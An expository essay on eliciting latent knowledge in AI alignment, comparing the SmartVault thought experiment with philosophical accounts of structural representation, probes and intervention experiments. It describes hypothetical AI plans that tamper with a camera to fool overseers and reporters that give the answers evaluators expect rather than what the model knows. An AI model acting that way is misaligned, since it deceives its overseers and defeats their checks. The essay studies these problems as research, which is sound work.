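# Structural representation and the notion of latent knowledge in AI alignment

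## Internal states, correlation and structural correspondence

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people want. A trained model may rely on a fact to do its task without ever stating it in its output, and the problem is how to get the model to report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the problem in this form, and it is still current. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training language models under several grades of oversight, starts from the same hypothesis that a model's internal features may track the truth while its outputs fit whatever the evaluator can check.

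Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. The owner watches the diamond through a camera, but the machinery for stopping robbers is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The core of this AI is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure tries many action sequences to find one whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

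Many of these sequences are too intricate for a person to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake. Another might tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond when the pedestal is empty. On camera, these sequences look as good as a successful defence, so the search will pick them just as readily.

Yet the predictor seems to "know" that the diamond is gone. It correctly forecast what the camera would show after the camera had stopped showing the room, and Christiano and colleagues argue that it could not have done so without taking the tampering into account. If they are right, people could add a reporter, a component trained to answer questions from the predictor's internal states. (The hope is for a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's own information into human terms; the fear is of a "human simulator", which answers with what a human would conclude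 from the same footage.)

The argument is good as far as it goes, but "taking into account" could describe very different internal states. The predictor might have something like a floor plan of the vault, in which the diamond's position changes as the thief moves. Or it might have a single number that rises whenever a plan contains a certain pattern of commands, because that pattern came before a frozen picture in the training footage. This leaves open whether a trained network contains a model of the world that someone could read out, or only states that correlate with its outputs. One possible test is whether an internal structure matches what the network deals with, and whether the network uses that match.

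### Networks, activations and probes

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The activation of a layer of n units is the list of n numbers it computes for a given input. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that one can treat this list as a point in a space of n dimensions. For a layer of two units, that space is a plane. A large layer has thousands of dimensions, which nobody can picture, but two points can still lie close together or far apart. People who look for structure inside a network are mostly looking for geometric relations like these.

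Training sets a network's weights automatically. It runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. Gradient descent then works out which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. This process repeats many times. For the SmartVault's predictor, the loss would compare predicted footage with real footage, so the diamond would affect it only through pixels. If the activations come to carry information about the diamond itself, that is either because the information helped predict the pixels or because it arose by accident.

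A language model is also a neural network trained as a predictor, but on text instead of footage. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the loss depends on how these probabilities compare with the token that actually came next. Many language models then go through a second round of training, in which the signal comes from people's preferences between answers.

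To find out what information activations carry, researchers often use a probe, a small separate model trained to read a property off them. They run the network on many inputs, record each activation along with the property they care about, and fit the probe to predict the property from the activation. A linear probe does this with little more than a weighted sum. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes work by Cencerrado and colleagues, who took a language model's activation right after it had processed a question, before it had produced any of the answer, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probe beat chance on trivia questions, but mathematical reasoning proved harder. The activation was therefore correlated with the correctness of the coming answer, but this does not establish what it represents, since a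 probe could also beat chance if the activation only marked hard questions as hard. And because the probe is separate from the model, its success leaves open whether the model itself uses the information the probe picks up.

### Correlation and indicators

The least that an internal state can do is vary along with something else. Mutual information measures how closely it does so. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses this measure to define what it is for an internal state to carry information about a feature:

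I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X), the entropy of X, is the average surprise at learning the value of X. H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. In bits, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0.

Suppose a technician tests a smoke alarm by letting in smoke on half of the trials, in random order. X is whether there is smoke, and Y is whether the alarm sounds, so H(X) is 1 bit. The alarm sounds on 90% of the trials with smoke and 10% of the trials without. When it sounds, the chance of smoke is 0.9, and the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. When it stays silent, the chance of smoke is 0.1, and the remaining entropy is the same. H(X|Y) is therefore about 0.47 bits, and I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is about 0.53 bits. A perfect alarm would carry the whole bit, and an alarm with a flat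 battery would carry no information, because H(X|Y) would equal H(X).

This figure depends on both the alarm and its surroundings. If the same alarm hangs in a kitchen where someone checks it once a day, and there is smoke on one day in a thousand, H(X) drops to about 0.011 bits. The alarm's error rates are unchanged, but it supplies only about 0.0025 bits of information about the smoke, and more than 99% of its soundings are false. Yetman also points out that the measure is symmetric, so the smoke carries exactly as much information about the alarm as the alarm carries about the smoke, although nobody thinks that smoke represents alarms. For Yetman, carrying information is only one of several conditions on representation. The others concern whether the system can use the information and what the state does in producing behaviour.

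An indicator is an internal state that varies reliably with one condition and, if it represents anything, does so by varying in this way. A smoke alarm is an everyday example. Artiga (2026) gives a biological one in *Understanding Structural Representations*. Nocturnal crickets have hearing organs sensitive to the ultrasound that bats emit as they hunt, and Artiga imagines a cell in such an organ with just two states, on for ultrasound and off for none.

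### Maps

Other representations depend on relations among their parts. Underground maps and nautical charts are the standard examples, and what they have in common with the things they depict is a structural correspondence. To define it, take a set of internal states v₁, v₂ and so on (philosophers call them vehicles, because they do the representing) and some relation R that holds between certain pairs of them. On the other side take a set of external things and a relation S between those. There is a structural correspondence if some mapping f assigns each state to a thing in such a way that, for every pair of states,

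R(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if S(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

Two states stand in the inner relation exactly when the things they map to stand in the outer relation. Williams stresses that the two relations can be of quite different kinds, since only their pattern has to match.

An imaginary railway has four stations, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dale, and its only tracks run from Birch to each of the other three. A diagram on paper has four dots, a, b, c and d, with an ink line from b to each of the others. The mapping f takes a to Alder, b to Birch and so on. R is "an ink line joins them" and S is "a track joins them directly". Of the six pairs of dots, ink lines join ab, bc and bd, and tracks directly join the matching stations. No line joins ac, ad or cd, and no track directly joins their stations. All six pairs agree, so the correspondence holds regardless of how the dots are spaced.

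Now compare the map with a control panel of four lamps, each of which lights up when the railway's only train is at its station. The lamps are perfect indicators. If the train is equally often at each station, they carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits about its location, which is the maximum possible. But suppose that Birch closes, no train can pass through it, and a passenger wants to know whether they can still get from Alder to Dale. With the map, the passenger can cross out b and see that no line leads from a to d any more. Knowing which lamp is lit doesn't help. Somebody who watched the panel for a day could work out the layout from the order in which the lamps came on, but the layout would then be recorded in that person's notes, which would be a map.

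Yetman points out that the same map can be used for many journeys. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and likewise how the owner gets between any other two points in the city.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, use a thermostat to explain why relations matter to the map and not to the lamps. In the thermostat, a strip of two metals bends with the temperature and switches the furnace. The strip's shapes resemble the temperatures in structure, since its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 34 °C than to its shape at 17 °C. If the strip were altered so that the shape for 33 °C was closer to the one for 17 °C, the thermostat would work as well as before, as long as each temperature still produced its own shape and each shape still switched the furnace the right way. By contrast, a passenger using the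 railway map would get lost if its lines were redrawn at random.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add that a map is useful when the thing it depicts is absent. A person can use one to plan next month's trip or consider a route they will never take, whereas the strip only bends in response to the current temperature. The SmartVault's predictor is like the person planning a trip, because it forecasts the results of plans that nobody has carried out and must allow for tampering that has not happened. This makes a map-like state more plausible, but it does not show that the predictor has one. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski allow that an indicator and its target may be linked only by a common cause. Here the plan could be that cause, producing the number inside the predictor now and the tampering later.

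Correspondences, however, are very easy to find. Four teacups correspond to the railway if we pair them with its four stations in any order and count two cups as "partners" whenever a track joins their stations. Artiga shows that even the cricket's cell has a correspondence, because one can match the ratio between its two firing rates with the ratio between the frequencies of ultrasound and ordinary noise. Theorists therefore rarely take a correspondence alone to make something a representation. Most also require exploitation, meaning that the system uses the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task.

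### Place cells

The usual example of an inner map comes from the rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation. O'Keefe and colleagues discovered place cells there, which are neurons that fire when the rat is at a particular spot. According to the review *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*, a new set of cells began to fire when the rat moved to another part of the platform, and only a few dozen cells are active for any one location. O'Keefe suggested that an observer could fairly easily work out the rat's location from the firing, much as a probe extracts information from a network's internal states. So far, this makes each cell an indicator of location.

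The map, if there is one, lies in the links between the cells. Williams explains that cells for adjacent places strongly excite one another, so they tend to fire together. The railway definition applies if we match each cell to its place and let R be strong mutual excitation and S be adjacency. The links probably form as the rat explores and its cells fire one after another, much as the person watching the panel worked out the layout from the order in which the lamps lit up.

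Rats also seem to use these links. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe place cells that fire in sequence while the rat is asleep or planning a route, in orders that match paths it could take. They report the suggestion that the animal runs through several routes in this way and chooses the shortest. They also imagine distorting the links between place cells in a rat that has learned a maze. If the rat relies on the correspondence, it should get worse at finding food as the distortion increases.

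It is less clear what the links correspond to. Dabaghian, Brandt and Frank (2014), in *Reconceiving the hippocampal map as a topological template*, point out that place cells respond to a wide range of stimuli besides location. They recorded from rats on tracks that changed shape, to separate how places connect from the distances and angles between them. They propose that the cells may follow the connections more than the geometry. The rat's map would then be closer to the railway diagram than to a street plan. A rat with such a map could work out that a closed passage cuts it off from its food, but would struggle to plan a shortcut across ground it had never crossed.

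## What eliciting latent knowledge assumes about a model

Researchers can record from a rat's cells, but the SmartVault's predictor is imaginary, so Christiano and colleagues have to suppose something about its insides. They do so as part of a game between two players. A builder proposes a way to train a reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that training would produce a bad one. If the situation is possible, even if it is unlikely, the builder has to propose something better. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however training happens to shape the model, because a method that works only for today's models might fail once AI systems can outsmart people.

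The builder first proposes asking the reporter about situations that people fully understand, and training it to give the answers they would give. These situations come from letting a weak AI run the vault, since people can follow what it does and any tampering with the camera is clumsy enough for them to notice. The reporter branches off from the middle of the predictor, after the predictor has inferred what is happening and before it generates the footage. The builder hopes that a reporter that learns to answer easy questions truthfully will also answer hard ones truthfully, since the most natural way to answer may be to put what the predictor has already inferred into words.

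### Two Bayes nets

The breaker replies with a test case in which the predictor makes its forecasts with a Bayes net. A Bayes net, or Bayesian network, is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never lead round in a circle. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. To find the probability of a complete state of affairs, one multiplies the right entries from all the tables:

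P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × P(v₂ | pa₂) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. Working forwards through the net is easy, because one can pick values for the variables at the top and then for those below them. Inference, working back from an observation to its likely causes, can be much harder, because many combinations of causes might explain the same observation.

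The predictor's net has a variable for the sequence of actions, one for the footage so far and one for the footage to come. It can have any number of other variables in between, from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor fixes the actions and the earlier footage, infers probabilities for everything else and outputs those for the later footage. People have their own net. They see the actions and both parts of the footage, infer the rest, and answer a question using the variables it concerns.

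An example with made-up numbers shows how the two nets can disagree. Suppose both contain the variables "the diamond is in the room", "the camera is frozen on an old picture" and "the picture shows a diamond", with arrows from the first two to the third. A frozen camera always shows a diamond, and a working camera shows one only if the diamond is there. The vault's AI is considering an odd sequence of commands. People see nothing wrong with the commands and keep their usual estimates of a 90% chance that the diamond will be in the room and a 1% chance that the camera will be frozen. But the commands would corrupt the camera's memory and open a back door. The predictor's tables reflect this, so its estimates are 5% and 98%.

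Now suppose the picture shows a diamond. In the human net, the chance of such a picture is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901, and the diamond is there in 0.9 / 0.901 of these cases, or about 99.9%. In the predictor's net, the chance of such a picture is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.981, and the diamond is there in only 0.05 / 0.981 of these cases, or about 5%. The predictor therefore forecasts the picture confidently, while its net implies that the picture will mislead people.

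People have the same evidence as the predictor here, since they see the commands as well as the footage, but they don't know what the commands do. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a similar case, in which a drone sends people everything from its camera and its laser scanner, but they can't interpret the laser readings, so the extra sensor doesn't help them.

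### Two reporters with the same loss

The direct translator works out the value of each human variable from the predictor's variables. The two sets of variables match one to one in the small example, but they rarely will in general. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there, while people might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator would then search the points for the diamond and check which of the human values covers its location. In the example with the frozen camera, it reports that the diamond is probably gone.

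The human simulator uses little of what the predictor has computed. It takes only the commands, the earlier footage and the predicted later footage, and determines what a person would conclude from them. In the example, it reports that the diamond is safe.

The two reporters have the same training loss. Suppose the loss is the share of training questions on which the reporter's yes or no differs from the person's. The human simulator always gives the person's answer, so its loss is zero. The direct translator gives the right answer according to the information in the predictor, and people also get these questions right, so its loss is zero too. The reporters differ only on questions that a person would get wrong, and people left those out of the training because they couldn't label them reliably.

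Labelling mistakes make this worse. If people mislabel one training question in 1,000, the direct translator has a loss of 0.001, while the human simulator still has a loss of zero because it copies the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues think there are promising ways to deal with this. For example, training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better, so that an honest answer to a doubtful question adds no loss. That seems reasonable, but it would only make the two losses equal again.

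The builder could try to break the tie with harder questions. One person operates the vault, tries to fool the others and then says what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find. The operator uses flaw 9, but an observer checks only for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copies this observer gets the question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right. The breaker responds with a better human simulator, which computes what a person would conclude after checking for all 100 flaws. This simulator does as well as the direct translator on every trick a human operator can devise, but it misses an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that people don't know.

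Friedl and colleagues turn this argument into theorems. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable value under the AI's own model of the world, given what the AI observes. An "evaluation simulator" gives the answer that its graders would think most probable, so a human simulator is one kind. They prove that training may produce an evaluation simulator even if the graders never make a mistake during training, provided that they would make one in some situation outside it. If the graders make mistakes during training in a pattern that the AI can learn, then under certain technical conditions every AI that performs as well as possible is an evaluation simulator.

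The paper's title suggests a stronger result than the theorem proves. The theorem shows only that training with perfect graders may go wrong, not that it will. It also applies only to training that doesn't favour one system over another when both perform equally well. Real training might favour the direct translator for another reason, perhaps its simplicity. Researchers could also examine a model's insides instead of relying on its answers, and the theorem is a good argument for trying this.

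### Seven signs that a model knew better

The predictor's insides are easy to examine in the test case because the breaker gave it a variable for the frozen camera. Christiano and colleagues accept that a real predictor would be messier. It might rely on simple correlations, or use different models for different situations. But they argue that a training method should still work for the tidy predictor, and that messiness is unlikely to make the problem easier. This is a fair defence of the game, since a method that fails even with a tidy predictor is not a solution. But it also means that the test case is no evidence that trained networks contain anything like a variable for the camera.

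What would it take, then, for a real network to know that the camera was frozen? Christiano and colleagues use "knowledge" for information that a model builds up because it helps to achieve a low loss. A video model, for instance, might infer the positions and velocities of objects in order to predict the next frame. They say openly that they have no formal definition. What they offer is a list of seven features that together strongly suggest that a model gave one answer while it knew that another was better. In plain words:

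1. The question is clearly about something in the outside world, both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
2. The two answers are very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them is large compared with the uncertainty about it.
3. The thing in question has observable effects that people roughly understand, although other things may affect what people observe as well.
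4. The model understands how people use the relevant words. It can predict what they would say about the thing, even in hypothetical cases, and it would answer correctly wherever people could work out the answer, if doing so lowered its loss.
5. The thing matters to the model's task, in that the best output would have been different if the thing had been different.
6. Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the thing, and this correlation is what gives the model a lower loss.
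7. On this particular input, the model's output gets a much lower loss than it would have got if the worse answer had been the better one, and this is because of the same feature.

The sixth and seventh signs matter most here because they concern what happens inside the model. Suppose one of the predictor's activations contains a number that rises when the camera is frozen, but later layers don't use it. A probe could find that number, but the predictor's loss would be just as low without it, so the sixth sign would be missing. If setting the number to its "not frozen" value changed the forecast to an empty pedestal, however, researchers would have good evidence that later layers use the number.

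The word "robustly" rules out some states that the model uses, such as a number tied to one pattern of commands, which would stop tracking the camera's state if somebody froze the camera in another way. But Christiano and colleagues don't say how many such changes a correlation has to survive. They also don't require anything like a map. A single number that tracked the state of the camera in all circumstances, as a very good smoke alarm tracks smoke, would meet their requirement as long as later layers used it.

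The seventh sign is needed because a model can rely on a feature in general but not on a given occasion. A predictor might track the camera most of the time, but on one input get the right picture by repeating the last frame, without relying on anything it represents about the camera.

This last sign is also more demanding than it looks. For the odd commands, let the loss be −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the picture that appeared. It gave a diamond a probability of 0.981, so the loss is about 0.03 bits when a diamond appears. If the camera had kept working and everything else had been the same, the picture would have shown an empty pedestal. The predictor gave that a probability of 0.019, so the loss would have been about 5.7 bits. The question "Is the camera frozen?" therefore passes.

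Once the camera is frozen, the picture and the predictor's loss are the same whether the diamond is stolen or stays in the room. A working camera would also show that picture if the diamond stayed. The predictor has to take account of the camera to get the picture right, but after the camera freezes it could stop keeping track of the diamond without increasing its loss, unless something later revealed the theft.

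The approach can still work despite this, because people could reject the plan once they learned that the footage was false, even if they didn't know where the diamond was. Christiano and colleagues also offer the seven signs as strong evidence, not as necessary conditions, so a model could know something without showing all of them. They allow that a model might show all seven and still, on reflection, not really have known. They also say they don't know how to test for the signs in an arbitrary case.

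### Narrow questions

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that research can proceed without a definition of latent knowledge if it sticks to narrow questions, which people already understand and whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. For example, if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one, the diamond is clearly gone. The reporter doesn't have to get unclear cases right, such as whether the diamond is still there after someone has replaced its carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

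Christiano and colleagues mostly want to know why things look normal. If a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05, the usual reason is that nothing has happened to it. If someone has swapped it for a carefully chosen copy, that explanation is clearly false, even if the swap relied on physics that nobody understands. The reporter doesn't have to explain the physics. It could even attribute the chair's unchanged appearance to chance, as long as it didn't give the usual explanation.

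They apply the same idea to people who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, an AI that knows about viruses may answer that there was miasma, because the pattern these people call miasma has a real cause. If someone had poisoned the guests, that answer would be wrong. But they wouldn't reject a training method over a case like this, because the idea of miasma is too vague to put the right answer beyond dispute.

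*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also suggests that narrow answers are probably enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can settle the harder questions later. And if it becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. Narrow answers would miss some dangers, such as an advertisement that slowly changes someone's values in a way nobody understands. The paper has only tentative ideas for dealing with these.

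The restriction lets Christiano and colleagues set aside the nature of knowledge. The human simulator gets even the simplest questions wrong, however well the predictor understands the situation, and we can see that this is a failure without a theory of knowledge. In 2021, they could find an equally clear failure for every approach. They expect that later approaches may lead to a debate about what the model "really knows", and they would count reaching that stage as significant progress.

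"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is right about the breaker's side of the game. One clear failure is enough to reject a method, and such a failure would count as one on almost any account of knowledge. The builder's side is harder, because claiming that a method works means claiming that the model never knew better than it answered, in unclear cases as well as clear ones. The paper might accept a method with no clear failures, and perhaps that would be safe enough, but someone still has to decide which failures are clear.

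That is difficult from the start with a real network. The failures in the game are blatant only because the breaker has described what happens inside the predictor, and a trained network comes with no such description. Suppose its reporter answers that the diamond is safe, and the diamond turns out to be gone. The predictor's internal states may have contained the truth, and the reporter failed to pass it on. The thief's trick may have been new to the predictor too, or the predictor may have had only a number that tends to rise before frozen pictures. The wrong answer looks the same in each case. Work on paper can postpone the question of what knowledge is, but the question matters as soon as a reporter trained on a real network gives a wrong answer.

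### Four assumptions

Four things are true by construction in the Bayes-net test case but could be false of a trained network. The first is that some internal state carries the fact in question. In the test case, the fact is the value of a variable, or follows from the values of several. In a network, the argument for such a state is only as strong as the argument that the task requires it, which is stronger for the camera than for the diamond. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* points to some evidence from language models, reporting that Kadavath and colleagues found these models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that the estimates improve with scale. That suggests the models carry some information they don't state, though here too they might only be recognising hard questions.

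Eliciting latent knowledge also assumes that this state contributes to the prediction, which is what the sixth and seventh signs concern. A reporter's correct answers don't establish this, because a powerful enough reporter could infer the state of the camera from traces of the input that survive in the activations. Its answers might be useful, but they would come from the reporter's own inference rather than the predictor's latent knowledge.

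The third assumption is that a model's own view can be told apart from its model of a human's view. A predictor that forecasts footage with people in it probably contains some model of what people believe. Christiano and colleagues worry that researchers looking for a "there is a diamond" neuron might find a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron instead. They suggest that its relationships to other neurons might reveal the difference. In the example of the frozen camera, a state that stands for the diamond should change when the thief picks it up, while a state that stands for human belief should change only when the evidence that reaches people changes. This is a test of structure, and correlation alone can't distinguish the two states if they agree on every input that people can label. The problem is worse for language models, because one that calls a claim true may only be predicting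 what a person would write.

Finally, eliciting latent knowledge assumes that there is a right mapping from the model's internal states to human concepts. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely what this mapping should do, or even why it should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human net both make good predictions because each corresponds to reality, so a translator could go from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human net. Similarly, a dot on one diagram of a railway translates into a dot on another if both stand for the same station. But this relies on both diagrams showing stations. If one showed only the signals along the line, its reader could still forecast a good deal about the trains, but some of the other diagram's dots might have no counterpart. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the AI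 and the people who train it share the same variables. They acknowledge that without this assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something that matches nothing in the AI's model.

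## When a matching structure counts as a representation

No one can translate a dot on one railway diagram into a dot on another unless the first dot stands for a station, and the pattern of lines alone doesn't determine what the dot stands for. In the diagram with lines from b to a, c and d, dot a could stand for Alder and d for Dale. The lines fit equally well if a stands for Dale and d for Alder, because each of these stations has one track, which leads to Birch. The diagram matches the railway under all six ways of pairing the three outer dots with the three outer stations. It also matches a molecule of ammonia, in which one nitrogen atom has bonds to three hydrogen atoms.

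Structural theorists narrow this down by looking at how a system uses the correspondence. Williams takes a summary of their shared view from Lee and Calder (2023). On this view, a system undertakes some task, such as finding its way to a place, and the outcome depends on a mechanism with a part that structurally resembles the things relevant to the task. Success depends on how close the resemblance is. For example, a passenger who boards at Alder with a finger on dot a and follows the lines to Dale settles, by using the diagram this way, which railway it represents and which station each dot stands for.

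### Causal sensitivity and success relevance

Williams draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea to split exploitation into two parts. One is causal sensitivity, which requires later processing in the system to change when the relation among its internal states changes. Shea illustrates this by supposing that neurons differ slightly in colour. Someone could perhaps pair a person's neurons with nearby objects so that the neurons' relative hues preserved some relation among the objects. But no process in the brain takes the difference in hue between two neurons as input, so it is hard to believe that the hues represent anything.

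The numbering of units in a layer of an artificial network is a similar case. If an engineer swaps two units along with all their weights, the network still computes the same function. A correspondence that relies on the numbering therefore can't explain anything the network does.

Success relevance requires that the system's success depend on how well its internal structure matches the external one. Williams imagines that distances among points in the activation space of a frog's neurons happen to match the distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's brain may well be sensitive to distances in that space, but the frog would catch just as many flies if the asteroids were arranged differently, so the match does not help explain its success.

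We can check for both by damaging the railway diagram. Suppose passengers plan a journey between each of the six pairs of stations and always follow the diagram. With the correct diagram, all six journeys succeed. If we move the line between b and d so that it joins c and d instead, the diagram is wrong about whether two of the six pairs are directly linked. Three journeys fail, because every route to Dale now relies on a track from Cedar that doesn't exist. If we redraw the lines so that they all meet at c, the diagram is wrong about four pairs, and only the journey between Birch and Cedar succeeds. The passengers' routes change with the lines, which is causal sensitivity, and more journeys fail as the match gets worse, which is success relevance.

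### The capital-city experiment

To get evidence like this from a neural network, researchers have to change its activations while it runs. Williams's main example is an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who gave language models a prompt that stated the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the network added a particular vector, or list of numbers, to the activation from the previous layer. Without this addition, the model would have output "Poland" instead of "Warsaw".

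Merullo and colleagues then added this vector to activations from other prompts, at a point where the model was on course to output the name of a country. Adding it to an activation for China led to "Beijing", and adding it to one for Somalia led to "Mogadishu". The vector therefore works more like a step from a country to its capital, and can't just be an encoding of the answer "Warsaw".

In many cases the intervention moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible next tokens but didn't change its output. In 37% of cases it had no effect. It failed less often with some other relations, such as that between a verb and its past tense. So the models seem to use this step for some countries, but may find the capital in another way for others.

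Williams tentatively suggests how this could amount to causal sensitivity to a relation. Suppose a layer had only two units, with France at the point (1, 2) and Paris at (1, 5). The offset from France to Paris is (0, 3). If Poland is at (4, 1), the same offset leads to (4, 4), and the model answers correctly if Warsaw is there. In the earlier definition's terms, the inner relation R is "lies at this offset from" and the outer relation S is "is the capital of". On this account, the network would compute the offset from the example in the prompt and apply it to Poland, so changing the offset would change the answer.

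The experiment shows only that later layers respond to the added vector. The vector could be a signal to name a capital, which later layers carry out by some other means. A stronger test would be to change only the gap between France and Paris and see whether the answer about Poland changed too. Williams makes a similar point about an earlier study by Meng and colleagues (2022), who changed particular activations and traced the effects but did not test relations between activations. He adds that researchers have to establish causal sensitivity case by case. A network might respond to offsets but not to plain distance, or not to whether one region of activation space lies inside another.

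Even a perfect result would not settle whether the match is success-relevant, since the offsets might match real capitals or only the way people write about them. Which match matters depends on what counts as success for a language model, and Williams uses the model's training to try to answer that.

### Robust behaviour

Yetman thinks that success is the wrong thing to ask for. He proposes four conditions and argues that an internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if it meets all of them:

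1. Information: R carries information about z.
2. Exploitability: S is able to exploit that information.
3. Behaviour: exploiting it enables robust behaviour by S that relates to z.
4. Role: R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

He leaves open whether a state could represent something without meeting all four. His usual example is a map of Toronto. If its owner could only use it to soak up spilled milk, it would still carry information about the streets, but the owner couldn't exploit that information. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the inks, because nothing its owner does with it relates to ink.

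Yetman calls behaviour robust if small changes in the surroundings wouldn't disrupt it. He borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many conditions. If the squirrel represents the feeder and the space around it, one explanation covers every case. An explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would be different each time.

Shea ties representation to success. Yetman objects with another use of the map, in which its owner lines up the compass rose the wrong way round and takes only half of the right turns the map calls for. The owner now reliably gets lost, partly because of the map, but Yetman finds it absurd to conclude that the owner no longer has a map. For similar reasons, he rejects Harding's (2023) condition that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Harding reasons that misrepresentation explains failure. But a map on which only the highways are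 correct works perfectly well for a driver who never leaves them.

The highways are not a serious problem for Lee and Calder, who ask only for a resemblance to the things relevant to the task. The misused map is a better objection, because it shows that a representation doesn't have to produce success every time someone uses it. But a paper map is a map partly because people designed it for finding their way, and nobody designed the states inside a trained network. Without some link to success, it is hard to say why the frog's neurons don't represent asteroids. Yetman would presumably answer that none of the frog's behaviour relates to asteroids. That seems right for frogs, but for a system that only produces text, saying what its behaviour relates to is about as hard as saying what counts as success.

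His objection does help prevent a mistake that matters for latent knowledge. Someone who wants to misdirect a thief needs an accurate map. Likewise, a model might use an accurate internal picture of the vault to give false answers about it. If researchers equated success with true answers, they would conclude that the picture was not useful. To avoid this mistake, they would have to measure success by the task the model performs, which may be to satisfy the people who rate its answers.

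### A correlation that does work

The sixth and seventh signs that Christiano and colleagues list are closer to Williams's view than to Yetman's on this point. They require a robust correlation that lowers the model's loss, which is a form of success relevance where success means low loss.

Like the two signs, Yetman's four conditions do not require a map, because he counts both structural correspondence and ordinary causal correlation as ways of carrying information. A smoke alarm wired to a sprinkler would probably meet all four.

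A series of posts by Alex Flint, beginning with *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), connects philosophers' question about representation with alignment researchers' question about knowledge. Flint wanted a purely physical way to test a claim that knowledge is accumulating in a particular region, such as one part of a sealed shipping container full of plants, animals and computers. He was thinking of machines such as a robot vacuum cleaner that gathers detailed knowledge of the people in its household. Asking the machine what it knows would not help if it might deceive its owner.

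He first proposed that a region contains knowledge if it comes to look more and more like its surroundings, as a chart does while someone draws it. But the same chart stored in a computer's memory looks nothing like a coastline. He then tried mutual information. If one ran the container many times with an object in a different place each time, a computer that searched for the object with a camera would end up with information about its position. But light from the object also strikes the computer's case and leaves tiny physical traces there, so by this measure the case might contain as much knowledge as the computer.

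Counting only the information in a machine's digital states excludes the case, but by that measure a camera that records everything has more knowledge than a computer that has built a useful model from a few observations. Flint concluded that information is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge.

*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021) considers measuring knowledge by how it is used. In its example, a computer-driven go-kart is entering a right-hand bend when someone freezes the world and swaps in a left-hand bend. A go-kart that plans ahead has already committed to turning right, so it does worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend normally. Another go-kart, which drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, performs the same in both cases. So does a version of it that records everything on a hard drive but never reads the recordings. The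 loss in performance would measure how much the go-kart had come to know about the bend.

This clever test resembles the experiment with capital cities, in which researchers carried part of one situation over into another. But Flint rejected the definition because of a case in which a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast, and the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. The definition implies that there was no knowledge on board, which seems strange.

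An unused structure might still count as a representation if it could be exploited, as any sailor on the ship could have used the map. A comparable state in a network would be one that a probe can read but later layers don't use. Such a state would lack the sixth sign, which weakens the case for calling it latent knowledge but doesn't rule it out. An accurate record of the thief's movements would be useful to the diamond's owner whether or not the predictor relied on it, but the owner would have little reason to trust a state that makes no difference to the loss on any input. Training adjusts a network only through its loss, so nothing in training would keep that state accurate.

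### What a map would add

Even if a single reliable number can be latent knowledge, one reason to look for structure is that a single structure can contain the answers to many questions. A vault with 20 rooms and 25 doors has 190 pairs of rooms, so there are 190 × 25 = 4,750 questions of the form "Could a thief get from this room to that one if this door were locked?" A floor plan contains the answers to all of them. A predictor that relied on indicators would need a separate indicator for each question, and training would have to produce each of them.

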